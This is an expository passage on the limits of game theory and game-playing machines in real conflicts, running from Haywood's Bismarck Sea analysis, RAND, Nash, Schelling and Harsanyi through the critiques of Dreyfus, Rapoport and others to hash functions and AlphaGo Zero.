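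The numbers also have no natural scale. If we multiplied all of Smith's payoffs by ten and added three, they would still describe the same preferences, so we can't say he gained more than somebody else just because his number is larger.

### Two routes to Lae

Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, applied game theory to two decisions of the Second World War. One concerned a Japanese convoy ordered to carry troops from Rabaul, on New Britain, to Lae, in New Guinea, in early 1943. Bainbridge (2016) explains in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* that the Americans had learned the convoy's starting point, destination and date from radio intercepts, but not whether it would take the northern or the southern route. General George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces, had to decide where to concentrate his search planes. The payoffs are the days of bombing he could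 expect.

| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 | 2 |
| Search south | 1 | 3 |

Kenney wanted as many days of bombing as possible, and the Japanese wanted as few. Searching north guaranteed him at least two days, while searching south guaranteed only one. The northern route exposed the convoy to at most two days of bombing, and the southern route to as many as three. Since Kenney could guarantee two days and the Japanese could limit him to two, the value of the game is 2 and neither side has to choose at random. Both sides chose the north. Between 2 and 4 March, Allied aircraft sank eight transports and four destroyers, and at least 2,890 Japanese died.

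Haywood also wanted to examine how American commanders made decisions. Under official doctrine, they were to list their own courses of action and the enemy's, weigh each pair, and choose the most promising course given everything the enemy was able to do. In his Air University article, Haywood had shown that this means choosing the course with the best worst-case result. He considered this too conservative, because it treats the enemy as if he could find out the plan in advance. In one of his examples, plan 1 yields 0, 1 or 1, depending on which of three plans the enemy follows, and plan 2 yields 0.75, 0.5 or 0.5. Under the doctrine, the commander picks plan 2, which guarantees 0.5. A commander who instead chooses at random, with a probability of one fifth for plan 1 and four fifths for plan 2, gets 0.6 on average, whatever the enemy does.

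The Bismarck Sea table counts days of bombing, but Kenney wanted to sink ships. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, he had formed specialist squads for low-altitude attacks, and one American squadron had learned to bomb from masthead height, which let its crews hit the sides of ships consistently. A day of bombing by these crews did far more damage than a day of less accurate bombing, but the table counts them equally. It also has no column for cancelling the voyage, although the Japanese knew the voyage was risky. Of the options in the table, their best was to sail north, which they did.

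The solution is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. Suppose the convoy could expect 1.9 days of bombing instead of 2 if it sailed south while Kenney searched north, a difference too small for any staff officer to have estimated. The Japanese should then choose the northern route only about 52 percent of the time, while Kenney should search north about 95 percent of the time. The value of the game barely changes, from 2 to 1.95, but the advice to the Japanese changes from a definite choice to nearly a coin toss.

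Knowing the route would not have helped Kenney if the convoy sailed north, since he could expect two days by searching there anyway. The intercepts had already given him time to prepare, but that happened before the start of the game shown in the table. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, reports that facts revealed long after Haywood's article bear on its central argument.

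Half a century later, the US Army still had no official method for putting numbers on military worth. In *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, Cantwell (2003), an army officer, proposed a ten-step method and tested it on the Tannenberg campaign of 1914. Cantwell thought the challenge was reducing a complex military situation to a table, and that solving the finished table was the easy part.

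### Duels and nuclear targets at RAND

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, did a lot of work on game theory in its early years. Dalkey (1964), in *Games and Simulations*, recalls that its analysts were attracted by the minimax guarantee, which holds in a zero-sum game even if a commander announces his strategy in advance.

RAND analysts solved several duels over the timing of missile fire. In a simple version, two crews approach each other with one missile each. Both have the same chance of a hit, p, which rises as they get closer, and each crew can see when the other fires. A crew that fires first wins with probability p, because if it misses, its opponent can wait until it is certain to hit. A crew that lets its opponent fire first wins if the opponent misses, which has probability 1 − p. Both should therefore fire when p reaches one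 half.

*Some Military Applications of the Theory of Games*, a RAND paper, dealt with how to distribute forces among different places and times. *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing*, which condenses a 1953 study for the US Navy, deals with a similar problem in shipping. One side divides its ships and escorts among several routes, and the other divides its submarines.

Dalkey writes that the enthusiasm faded quickly because games with interesting military content were too hard to solve, even with the most powerful computers, and because military conflicts, apart from individual battles, are generally not zero-sum. In a nuclear war, for example, both sides can lose disastrously.

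He illustrates the second problem with a game in which each side aims either at the enemy's weapons or at what the enemy values most, such as its cities. Attacking weapons cannot prevent catastrophic damage if the enemy attacks cities. A side does better by aiming at cities if the enemy aims at weapons, and loses nothing by doing so if the enemy also aims at cities. The analysis therefore points to mutual destruction.

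Dalkey then let each side divide its forces between the two kinds of target, and changed the payoffs so that each side cared more about its own losses as it approached catastrophe. The symmetrical version has an equilibrium in which each side aims 37.5 percent of its force at the enemy's weapons and neither suffers critical damage. He warned that his payoffs probably vastly oversimplified what nations want. The prediction of mutual destruction also depended on assumed payoffs, which were even simpler.

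RAND's mathematicians also tried to model international politics with game-theory matrices. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of war-gaming at RAND, concludes that they failed because they could not represent human behaviour usefully and accurately in the matrices. RAND's social scientists responded with a political-military game, which universities and the State Department adopted.

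### Two firms and one market

In business, profit already provides a numerical score. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed competition between two producers in 1838, long before there was a general theory of games. In an illustrative version, the market price is 100 minus the total number of units that two firms make, and each unit costs 4 to make. If the firms make 48 units in total, the price is 52 and each unit earns a profit of 48.

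Suppose each firm can make either 24 or 32 units. The table shows one firm's profit, and the other firm faces the same table.

| | Rival makes 24 | Rival makes 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 1,152 | 960 |
| Make 32 | 1,280 | 1,024 |

As in the earlier example of two firms choosing a high or low output, both firms choose the higher output and earn less, 1,024 each instead of 1,152. Here the payoffs are calculated from a demand curve and a cost, which a firm can try to estimate from its sales and accounts.

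An output of 32 each is also the equilibrium when the firms can choose any output. If the rival makes r units, a firm that makes q units earns q × (96 − q − r). This profit is zero when q is 0 or 96 − r, and it peaks halfway between them. The best reply to 24 is therefore 36, the best reply to 36 is 30, and the best reply to 30 is 33. If the firms keep taking turns to make their best replies, their outputs approach 32. They don't need to know game theory to get there, as long as each can see what the other produced and work out its own best reply.

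The model assumes that the firms know the demand curve, sell identical goods and choose only how much to make. It also treats each decision as the last. Firms that compete every year can threaten to increase their output next year if the other does so now, and that threat may be enough to keep both at 24. An auction fits the definition of a game more closely than most markets do, because its rules are written down.

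### Dividing the gains from an agreement

Two governments can bind themselves by treaty to an outcome that is better for both than no treaty. But many treaties may do this, and the governments will disagree about which one to sign. Nash tried to determine the result from a few general conditions. He assumed that both sides are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows the other's preferences. His examples of such problems included trade between two states and wage talks between an employer and a union.

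Nash measures each possible agreement by what each side would gain compared with no agreement. He requires that no other agreement would give both sides more than the chosen one, and that the two gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. The choice must also stay the same if agreements they would have rejected anyway become unavailable, or if either side's payoffs are rescaled, since their scale is arbitrary. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two gains.

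In his example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. In return, Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 20 to Bill and 4 to Jack. Bill therefore gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Two small changes to this deal show how the rule works.

| Deal | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
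| Nash's solution | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Bill also gives his box | 8 | 6 | 48 |

Adding the gains instead would favor the deal in which Bill keeps the ball, by 18 to 17. But tripling all of Jack's payoffs, which changes nobody's preferences, would make that deal lose by 26 to 27. Multiplying the gains ranks the deals in the same order whether or not Jack's payoffs are tripled.

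Other reasonable conditions can lead to a different agreement. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that another set of axioms gives a unique solution in which each side gains in proportion to the most it could have hoped for. Suppose two countries are dividing a catch of 100 tonnes of fish, value every tonne equally and get nothing without a treaty. Both rules give 50 tonnes to each. If the second country's fleet can land at most 50 tonnes, Nash's rule still gives 50 to each, because that agreement remains available. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives about 67 to the first country and 33 to the second, because the first could have hoped for 100 and the second for only 50. The negotiators cannot choose between the rules by mathematics alone.

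### The advantage of tied hands

Schelling, an economist, was more interested in how one side can get more than its share of a bargain than in what a fair bargain would be. In his view, pure conflict is a special case, and the only wars that fit it are wars of complete extermination. Otherwise the opponents share an interest in avoiding mutual damage, and each can exploit this interest. For example, workers may get what they want by threatening a strike that never takes place.

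He imagines a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Suppose, to complete the example, that the seller would accept as little as $15,000. With money as the payoff, Nash's rule sets the price at $17,500, so each side gains $2,500. But before they agree, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,500 would now cost him $22,500, so he would rather walk away. If the seller knows this, he must choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling. The buyer has raised his gain to $4,000 by making one of his own options worse.

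The forfeit has to be large enough. If it were $3,000, the buyer would still be willing to pay up to $17,000, and the seller could hold out for that. The seller also has to know about the bet and be unable to undo it. Schelling points out that the seller might find the third person and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there will be no sale, though both would have gained from one.

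Governments can limit their own options in similar ways. American negotiators can refuse a concession more convincingly if Congress has fixed their position by law and will not meet again in time to change it. Schelling thought national representatives often seem to make public statements before a negotiation to stir up opinion at home that will not let them give way.

A threat also involves giving up a choice. The person who makes it says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. This is why a threat of nuclear retaliation can be hard to believe, and Schelling asked how a government could commit itself to carrying one out.

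In another of Schelling's examples, a man with six bullets holds up twenty people. They can overpower him if they are willing to lose six people and can decide which six. If he announces that he will shoot whoever moves first, he can deter them unless they find a way to move together. If he understands only a foreign language, they cannot deter him with threats. The number of people and bullets is the same each time, so a description of this conflict has to include who can communicate with whom and who can make a binding promise. Schelling criticised the game theory of his day for leaving these things out.

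### When the other side's payoffs are unknown

The seller in Schelling's example has to know what the house is worth to the buyer. Schelling thought that players of mixed-motive games usually lack such knowledge, and he criticised an example of von Neumann and Morgenstern's on these grounds. In that example, with numbers that Schelling supplied, a seller will accept any price above 10, one buyer would pay up to 15 and a second up to 25. The second buyer might pay the first up to 5 to stay out of the bidding, because without competition the price could fall from 15 to 10. But the first buyer cannot prove that he would have paid 15, and a speculator with no interest in the house could make the same claim. Schelling also asked how Americans could know how much the Russians would dislike a war that annihilated both countries. Even if the Russians were desperate to tell them, the Americans might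 have no reason to believe it.

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to include this kind of ignorance in the theory. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) lets players be uncertain about one another's payoffs, strategies or information, as long as each assigns probabilities to the possibilities. He then replaces this game with one that begins with a lottery, which determines what kind of player each one is, much as the deal in poker determines each player's cards. Every player knows the odds but sees only part of the result. In Part II (1968), he proves that each equilibrium of the new game corresponds to one of the original game, and vice versa.

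Suppose the seller of the house would still accept $15,000 but doesn't know whether it is worth $20,000 or $17,000 to the buyer. He can name one final price, and the buyer accepts any price up to what the house is worth to him. At $17,000 the seller is sure of a sale and gains $2,000. At $20,000 he gains $5,000, but only if the buyer is keen, meaning the house is worth $20,000 to him. The higher price is better for the seller if the probability of a keen buyer is above 40 percent. Below that, he does better to ask $17,000, and a keen buyer gets the house for $3,000 less than it is worth to him. A keen buyer therefore has a good reason to appear indifferent, which gives the seller a good reason to doubt him.

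Harsanyi's method requires the players' beliefs to be consistent, as if everyone had started from the same odds and then seen different parts of the lottery's result. If two governments have the same information and each gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning a war, no single lottery can produce both beliefs. Part III (1968) treats such cases separately, as inconsistent games. Another limit is that the lottery can include only possibilities that somebody has thought of.

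### Prediction, advice and clear thinking

The economist Roger Myerson, in his notes on *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), calls a Nash equilibrium "a complete prediction". In the two-firm market, for example, the model predicts a price of 36 and would be wrong if the price were 52. A game with several equilibria does not predict a single outcome.

Haywood hoped that game theory would eventually offer a better doctrine of decision than the official one, but he conceded in 1950 that it did not yet have a fully convincing one. He thought the theory would be worthwhile even if it only spurred officers to clarify their concepts. He agreed with von Neumann that exact methods are pointless where the concepts and issues are unclear, and told his fellow officers that they could hardly complain about the theory when they had done so little to clarify their own concepts.

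Schelling's claims were also modest. In 1960 he wrote that game theory had been extremely helpful in formulating problems and clarifying concepts, but that its promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled". He proposed using rational play as a benchmark for studying what people actually do. In the preface to the 1980 edition he recalled that a journal editor had made him delete a few two-by-two tables from an article on arms control to avoid intimidating readers. The response that pleased him most came from John Strachey, a former British defence minister, who told him that before reading the book he had not understood that conflict and common interest could exist in the same dispute.

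Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War, according to *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* in Military Strategy Magazine. But in *The World the Game Theorists Made*, the historian Paul Erickson describes how game theory gave social scientists, biologists and military strategists a common, flexible language for debating some of the most critical issues of the day.

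People can use this language even when every number in a table is a guess, since they can argue about the numbers and set the table aside. Wiener's machine would have to measure its success by the payoffs, so it would need numbers good enough to act on, which Haywood and Dalkey found the hardest to supply.

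## The case that real conflicts lack fixed rules and agreed aims

If the rules of a conflict kept changing, even exact payoff values would soon be out of date. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, raised this difficulty in his review of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. The review, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), describes how a machine might govern a country and why it might fail.

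### A machine to govern

Dubarle's *machine à gouverner* would collect information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the government, and calculate the most likely course of events. Facts about people allow only probable forecasts, but the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns already worked with probabilities. Dubarle thought the possibility of a chess-playing machine showed that machines could also choose a good move. He compared government to the games that von Neumann had studied. The state would be the best-informed player on every question and the only one to coordinate all the decisions. Without using any force from outside the game, it could leave everyone else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

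Unlike chess, these games have incomplete rules and a large number of players. (Wiener's English translation obscures the point by attributing the many players to "other games".) Dubarle added that the rules change, sometimes very fast, because they depend on the situations that play produces and on how people react to each result. His example was the previous month's American presidential election, in which the Gallup poll had failed to predict Harry Truman's victory. A voter who reads that her candidate is certain to win may stay at home, so a forecast can change the result, whereas nothing published about a chess position changes which moves are allowed.

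Dubarle saw only two ways to make such a game stable enough for a machine. Most players might not know what was going on, and better-informed players might even keep them ignorant. Or people might willingly leave decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. Either way, the population has to become predictable before the machine can predict it. Dubarle feared a world state in which deliberate injustice was the condition for the "statistical happiness" of the masses. He was calmer by September 1950, when he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it (Triclot, *La machine à gouverner*, 2010).

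Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, answered that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. It could not account for the vast range of possibilities in human affairs, and could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had disappeared. He worried more that some people would use such machines to control the rest, or that political leaders would adopt techniques as narrow as a machine's. He thought groups of officials on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this by applying a mechanical technique to policy.

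In the same discussion, Wiener contrasted know-how with "know-what", the ability to decide what our purposes are to be, and suggested that the United States had little of it. The distinction matters for his later claim about game-playing machines because somebody has to settle the purpose before anyone can measure success. The rules of checkers settle it, but members of a government at war may disagree about whether they are fighting for territory, a treaty or the next election, and they may change their minds during the fighting.

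### Ten years between revisions

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener suggested that people could formalise business as a game, but he also fiercely attacked economists for trying to be exact. He pointed out that figures for steel production change their meaning whenever an invention alters how people make steel, and whenever demand or competing materials change. He expected even the first aluminium skyscraper to affect all future demand for structural steel. The rules of the economic game therefore undergo important changes "say, every ten years", and he thought the game uncomfortably resembled the Queen's croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*. He called applying precise formulae to such loosely defined quantities "a sham and a waste of time". He also cited the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who had found that commodity markets fluctuate much more wildly than people had supposed, partly because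 traders study the market's own irregularities.

The two passages do not strictly contradict each other. Wiener wrote only that war and business *may* be formalised, and anyone can define a formal game to represent business. In criticising the economists, he denied that the numbers in such a game would keep the same meaning for long. A machine that wins the game has therefore learned business only as far as the game resembles the real thing, and only until the rules are next revised.

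How much a revision every ten years matters depends on how many trials fit between revisions. A shop that adjusts its prices every day gets about 3,650 results in ten years, while a steel company that builds a new mill every five years gets two. The shop's machine might learn a good policy well before the rules change, but the steel company's could not. Wiener could therefore be right in both passages, about different parts of business. His complaint about measurement is harder to answer, because more trials do not help if the meaning of the recorded number has changed.

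Wiener proposed a human judge for tasks without a formal test. For example, an expert translator could correct a translating machine's exercises as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's. He thought learning machines that need such an expert would have far more uses than fully mechanical ones. But he warned that "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts."

### Payoffs for national survival

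Some game theorists also had doubts. According to Zagare's *Explaining the Long Peace* (2017), game theory met few objections while analysts applied it to military tactics, but it drew a backlash when they extended it to questions of war and peace. The critics included Oskar Morgenstern himself, in 1961, and the mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport, in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964).

Rapoport's work raises the problem of where the payoffs come from. The New York Review of Books, reviewing several of his books in 1970, explained that a player may gain or lose things such as loyalty or prestige. The numbers an analyst assigns to these look exact even when their basis is vague.

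Small differences between such figures can reverse the advice. Suppose a government in a crisis can either make a concession or stand firm, and standing firm leads either to success or to nuclear war. As in Nash's example of the cars, the best outcome has a payoff of 1 and the worst a payoff of 0. If the concession is worth 0.95, the government should stand firm when the risk of war is below 5 percent. If it is worth 0.99, the government should stand firm only when the risk is below 1 percent. When the risk is 3 percent, the two figures lead to opposite advice, and it is hard to see how anyone could show which is right.

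Rapoport called game theory's limitations as a guide to rational decisions in conflicts "severe and, in our opinion, insuperable". He compared its usefulness to that of psychology, which can give people insight without telling them how to manipulate one another. He also accused the nuclear strategists of treating international relations as a zero-sum game, though two of them, Schelling and Dalkey, had insisted that the two sides' interests partly agree.

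Rapoport's experiments suggest that fixed rules and known payoffs may not determine the result. Pairs of students played a game with the same structure as the two firms' choice between high and low output. Each player could cooperate, as a firm does by keeping its output low, or defect. They played for real money and could not communicate. After 300 rounds, more than half of the pairs of men had settled into steady cooperation, while women cooperated less. Some players went on cooperating at a loss, hoping that a partner who kept defecting would start to cooperate, but they failed about two and a half times as often as they succeeded.

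The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also objected that game theory ignores the conflict within each competitor. Players of a real game can disregard their opponent's losses with a clear conscience, because both agreed to the contest. In business or war, people may regret the harm they do to an opponent and do it anyway. A game theorist could answer that payoffs include whatever a player cares about, including the opponent's welfare. That is correct, but the analyst must then also measure how much each player cares about the other.

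Game theory can give definite results about politics when the rules are written down. A simple majority in Congress can pass a bill, but it takes two thirds to override the president's veto. Rapoport reported that R. Duncan Luce and Arnold Rogow had calculated how much power this gives the president, depending on how many legislators always vote with their party. They found that the president's power is greatest when his own party controls about 55 percent of Congress. They didn't need to assign a payoff to national honour, because a bill either passes or fails.

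The political scientist Philip Green took the case against the strategists further in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* and expanded it in his book *Deadly Logic* (1966). He granted that von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown in theory how to derive payoffs, but saw no reason to believe anyone could do so for the goods at stake in national survival. A mixed-motive conflict may also have several bargains that both sides would accept. To predict which one they will choose, an analyst needs what Luce and the mathematician Howard Raiffa called a complete psychological and economic profile of the opponents, which no deterrence theorist had.

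Green's most basic complaint was that game theory is static while "the real 'game' of conflict" is always changing. He argued that people in a conflict cannot be sure whether they are stating a policy, a strategy or a tactic, or even who the players are. But the definition of a game starts with its players and strategies. Harsanyi's method can allow for several possible games, but only if somebody can list them.

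Green was just as sceptical of Schelling's attempt to replace formal theory with experiments. In one experiment, two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two piles, and they received their shares if their divisions matched, which they often did. Schelling compared the obvious choice, an equal split, to the obvious line between using nuclear weapons and not using them, which enemies might respect without a treaty. Green objected that the participants shared a culture, played for tiny or imaginary stakes and had no quarrel with each other. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch induced something like real hostility in similar experiments, he tentatively reached the opposite conclusions to Schelling's.

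In 1964, Dalkey, at RAND, called the prevailing pessimism about game theory in military analysis premature. Schelling later came closer to the critics' view, at least about what had happened. In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled hoping that game theorists would turn towards practical applications, and said he now thought that hope had been mistaken. With a few exceptions, they had stayed "at the mathematical frontier".

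### The racetrack and the chessboard

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that digital computers could be programmed for only two of them. He thought the other two required abilities that these computers could not have, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones.

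One of his examples was a bet on a horse race. A horse's past form matters, but so might its allergy to goldenrod, a fight between the jockey and the owner, or any of endless other factors. A machine that tried to consider everything would never finish. If it left out factors that might matter, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. A chess player doesn't have this problem, because nothing outside the position and the rules can change which moves are legal or who has won.

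The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, wrote a long and scathing reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He answered the racetrack example by pointing out that human gamblers overlook things too. He argued that any person will sometimes do worse than another, so the same failing in a machine does not show that it lacks ordinary intelligence. Papert called the mistake of thinking it does the "superhuman human fallacy".

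He also accused Dreyfus of treating a procedure as impossible merely because he could not imagine it. Dreyfus had argued that a chess program could not define "danger", because whether one piece is in danger depends on other threats, and those depend on which pieces are in danger. Papert replied that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. The factorial of 3 is therefore 3 × 2 × 1 × 1, or 6. Each step uses a smaller number until it reaches 0, so the definition is not circular.

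Dreyfus's own dividing line differed from the one between closed games and open situations. He thought people could program tic-tac-toe and checkers, but that progress in chess and Go would have to wait for a new kind of computer. Papert could find no principle behind this division. Working out every line of play is hopeless in checkers as well as in chess, although a typical checkers position has only about 7 legal moves. While one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT beat him soundly. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at both chess and Go on digital computers, so Dreyfus had drawn the line in the wrong place. Success at board games does not answer the separate racetrack argument.

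Papert's best reply to that argument concerns the word "game". A dictionary he quoted defined a game as a contest by set rules for amusement or a stake. But solitaire involves no contest, and aerobatic flying does involve one but is not usually called a game. Dreyfus concluded that the use of such words does not follow rules, so no program could reproduce it. Papert asked his readers to imagine a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Observers could describe its criterion roughly but might never work it out exactly, even though a program is applying it. A machine may therefore be able to apply a rule that people have failed to write down. Wiener relied on the same point when he argued that a machine could learn to play well without anyone explaining how.

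One section of the reply is ironically headed "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". Dreyfus had quoted Wiener as saying that chess machines could already answer the moves of a master game correctly up to some point in the middle game, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener admitted that when they go wrong "they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Papert showed that Wiener was contrasting the weakness of chess programs with the strength of checkers programs, which clears him of exaggerating about chess. Wiener did exaggerate about checkers, however. In the same passage he said that experts already recognised the checkers program's play, up to the endgame, as better than a master's, but Samuel's program went on to lose almost every game it played against Hellman and Oldbury.

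Papert refuted the claim that digital computers cannot deal with open situations, but he did not show that any machine of his time could, and his own examples suggest that they were far from doing so. A program by Daniel Bobrow could solve algebra problems written in English, such as a puzzle in which Jane is three times as old as Mary was at an earlier time, because it was built to treat every story as a description of an algebraic relationship. Bobrow had closed the situation in advance, which nobody can do at a racetrack or in a war. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that had to understand speech, images or ordinary text.

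### Who gives the problem its structure

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that no sharp boundary separates well-structured problems from the rest. Roughly, a problem is well structured if a machine can test any proposed solution, represent the possible situations and moves, and search them with a practical amount of computing. Even chess looks less well structured over a whole game or a series of games, because the player remembers new considerations and changes the basis for choosing a move.

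Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client's wishes are vague, and nobody could write down a complete test of a good house at the start. The architect works on one part at a time and recalls the requirements for that part only then. At any moment, the problem may be as definite as choosing a heating system. Simon concluded that much of solving a problem consists of giving it a structure, and he saw no need for a new kind of mental process to explain this. He acknowledged that a designer who solves the parts separately may neglect the connections between them.

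The argument gives good reason to think that a vague task can be made more precise. A general staff can break a campaign into transport, supply and the placement of guns, and each part may have a usable measure of success. But a general staff, unlike an architect, faces an enemy who studies its plans and tries to ruin them. An architect also has a client who can eventually say whether the house is good. The two sides in a war have no common client, and people on the same side may want different things.

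Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was more concerned with whether machines should do such work than whether they could. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished between deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, and choosing, which requires judgement and depends on a person's values. He argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make computers wise. ELIZA, which he wrote in the 1960s, had shown how easily people overestimate a program. It imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules for rearranging the user's sentences, yet some users confided in it. His objection does not depend on how well a machine performs, so better performance alone cannot refute it, and it does not predict what machines will be unable to do.

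### Forecasting real conflicts

If analysts can identify the players, moves and payoffs of real conflicts, game theorists should be good at predicting how those conflicts end. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested this in a 2002 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. He gave people descriptions of six real conflicts, disguised to prevent recognition, and asked them to choose from a short list the decision that the parties had eventually made. In one conflict, artists had occupied a museum to demand government support.

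Some participants were experts in game theory. Others, mostly students, used their unaided judgement. A third group acted out the conflicts, each person playing one of the parties, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. The percentages are averages over the six conflicts.

| | Participants | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Unaided judges | 290 | 207 | 28% |
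| Role-players | 933 | 158 | 64% |

The unaided judges did about as well as if they had guessed. In 2005 Green published another comparison, covering eight conflicts. The role-players were again right about twice as often as the game theorists, who this time did little or no better than people using unaided judgement.

Game theorists have reasonable objections to this test. Six or eight conflicts are a small sample, and the experts who agreed to take part may not have been typical. They had only a short description of each conflict and no payoffs, so they had to guess what each side wanted. Some may have relied on intuition instead of building a model. The results show that training in game theory gave little help when the inputs were missing, which is the situation Rapoport and Philip Green had described, but they cannot show whether the theory fails when its inputs are good. The role-players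 did not have the payoffs either, but they could react to one another's moves as the dispute developed.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita claims a much better record for his computer models, which use ideas from game theory to forecast political decisions. Specialists on the country or dispute first list the players, meaning everyone who can influence the decision. They then place each player's preferred outcome on a numerical scale and estimate the player's influence and how much the player cares about the issue. In an early version, the model multiplies influence by concern to get each player's weight, and finds the position with half the total weight on either side. It then simulates how the players might bargain, threaten and shift their positions.

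Suppose three ministries favour spending 20, 50 and 90 million on a project. Their influence is 40, 50 and 100, so on influence alone the third would get its way. But if their levels of concern are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, multiplying influence by concern gives them weights of 36, 40 and 30. These total 106, and the midpoint, 53, falls within the second ministry's share, so the first forecast is 50 million. A specialist who overestimated the third ministry's concern could easily have forecast 90 million.

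Supporters often say that the model has been right about 90 percent of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, who reported in the 1980s that forecasts with a version of the model had reached roughly that accuracy. He gave about the same figure for the agency's conventional forecasts, but said the model's were more precise, hitting the exact outcome about twice as often.

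This record does not contradict Kesten Green's results, because the two methods started from different information. Green's game theorists read a brief account of an unfamiliar dispute, while the agency's model used estimates from people who had followed the politics closely. The 90 percent rate also doesn't mean much without knowing how hard the questions were, and the agency's ordinary analysts evidently found many of them easy. The model may well improve on the specialists' conclusions, but it still depends on them to identify the players and what they want.

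## What a machine needs besides a measure of success

People in a real conflict may disagree about what counts as success. Wiener's claim can also fail when everyone agrees on the measure, and the clearest example comes from cryptography.

### A perfect check that teaches nothing

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length, such as a file or a password, into a string of bits of fixed length, called a digest. Anyone can compute the digest of a proposed input in a tiny fraction of a second and compare it with a target. But finding an input that produces a randomly chosen digest is expected to be computationally infeasible, according to *Preimage resistance*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST.

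The task meets Wiener's condition, but as with the safe with the ten-digit code, a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. Changing one letter of the input scrambles the whole digest, so an input whose digest has all but one bit right is no closer to the answer than one whose digest has half its bits right. DevPath, a site for programming courses, explains that a digest of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values and that guessing takes about 2ⁿ attempts. That is about a million attempts for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. For 128 bits, a machine making a trillion guesses per second would need about 10¹⁹ years.

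A mathematician might find a flaw in a particular hash function, and nobody has proved that all hash functions lack one. But the mathematician would find it by studying the function, and the scores given to failed guesses would not help. This example contradicts the verifier's law unless "possible to solve" means feasible with the computing power available.

Go has no clearer measure of success than this, yet machines learned it in days.

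### Known rules

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by imitating the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its neural network, which takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

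Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. At each step of a simulation, it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the move's average value in the search so far, and U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If U equals this fraction, a move with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.4 that the search has tried nine times scores 0.54. A move with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.3 that it has tried once scores 0.55, so the search takes the second move, which it has tried less often.

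The program then chooses its actual move according to how often the search tried each one, which usually gives much stronger play than the network's first guess. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimate closer to the result of the game, so the next search is stronger. Samuel had also corrected his formula against a deeper search, but he had to fix one term by hand to stop the program from drifting away from good play. In AlphaGo Zero, the result of each finished game prevents that drift.

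After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. Imitation made this network stronger at first but limited its later progress. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

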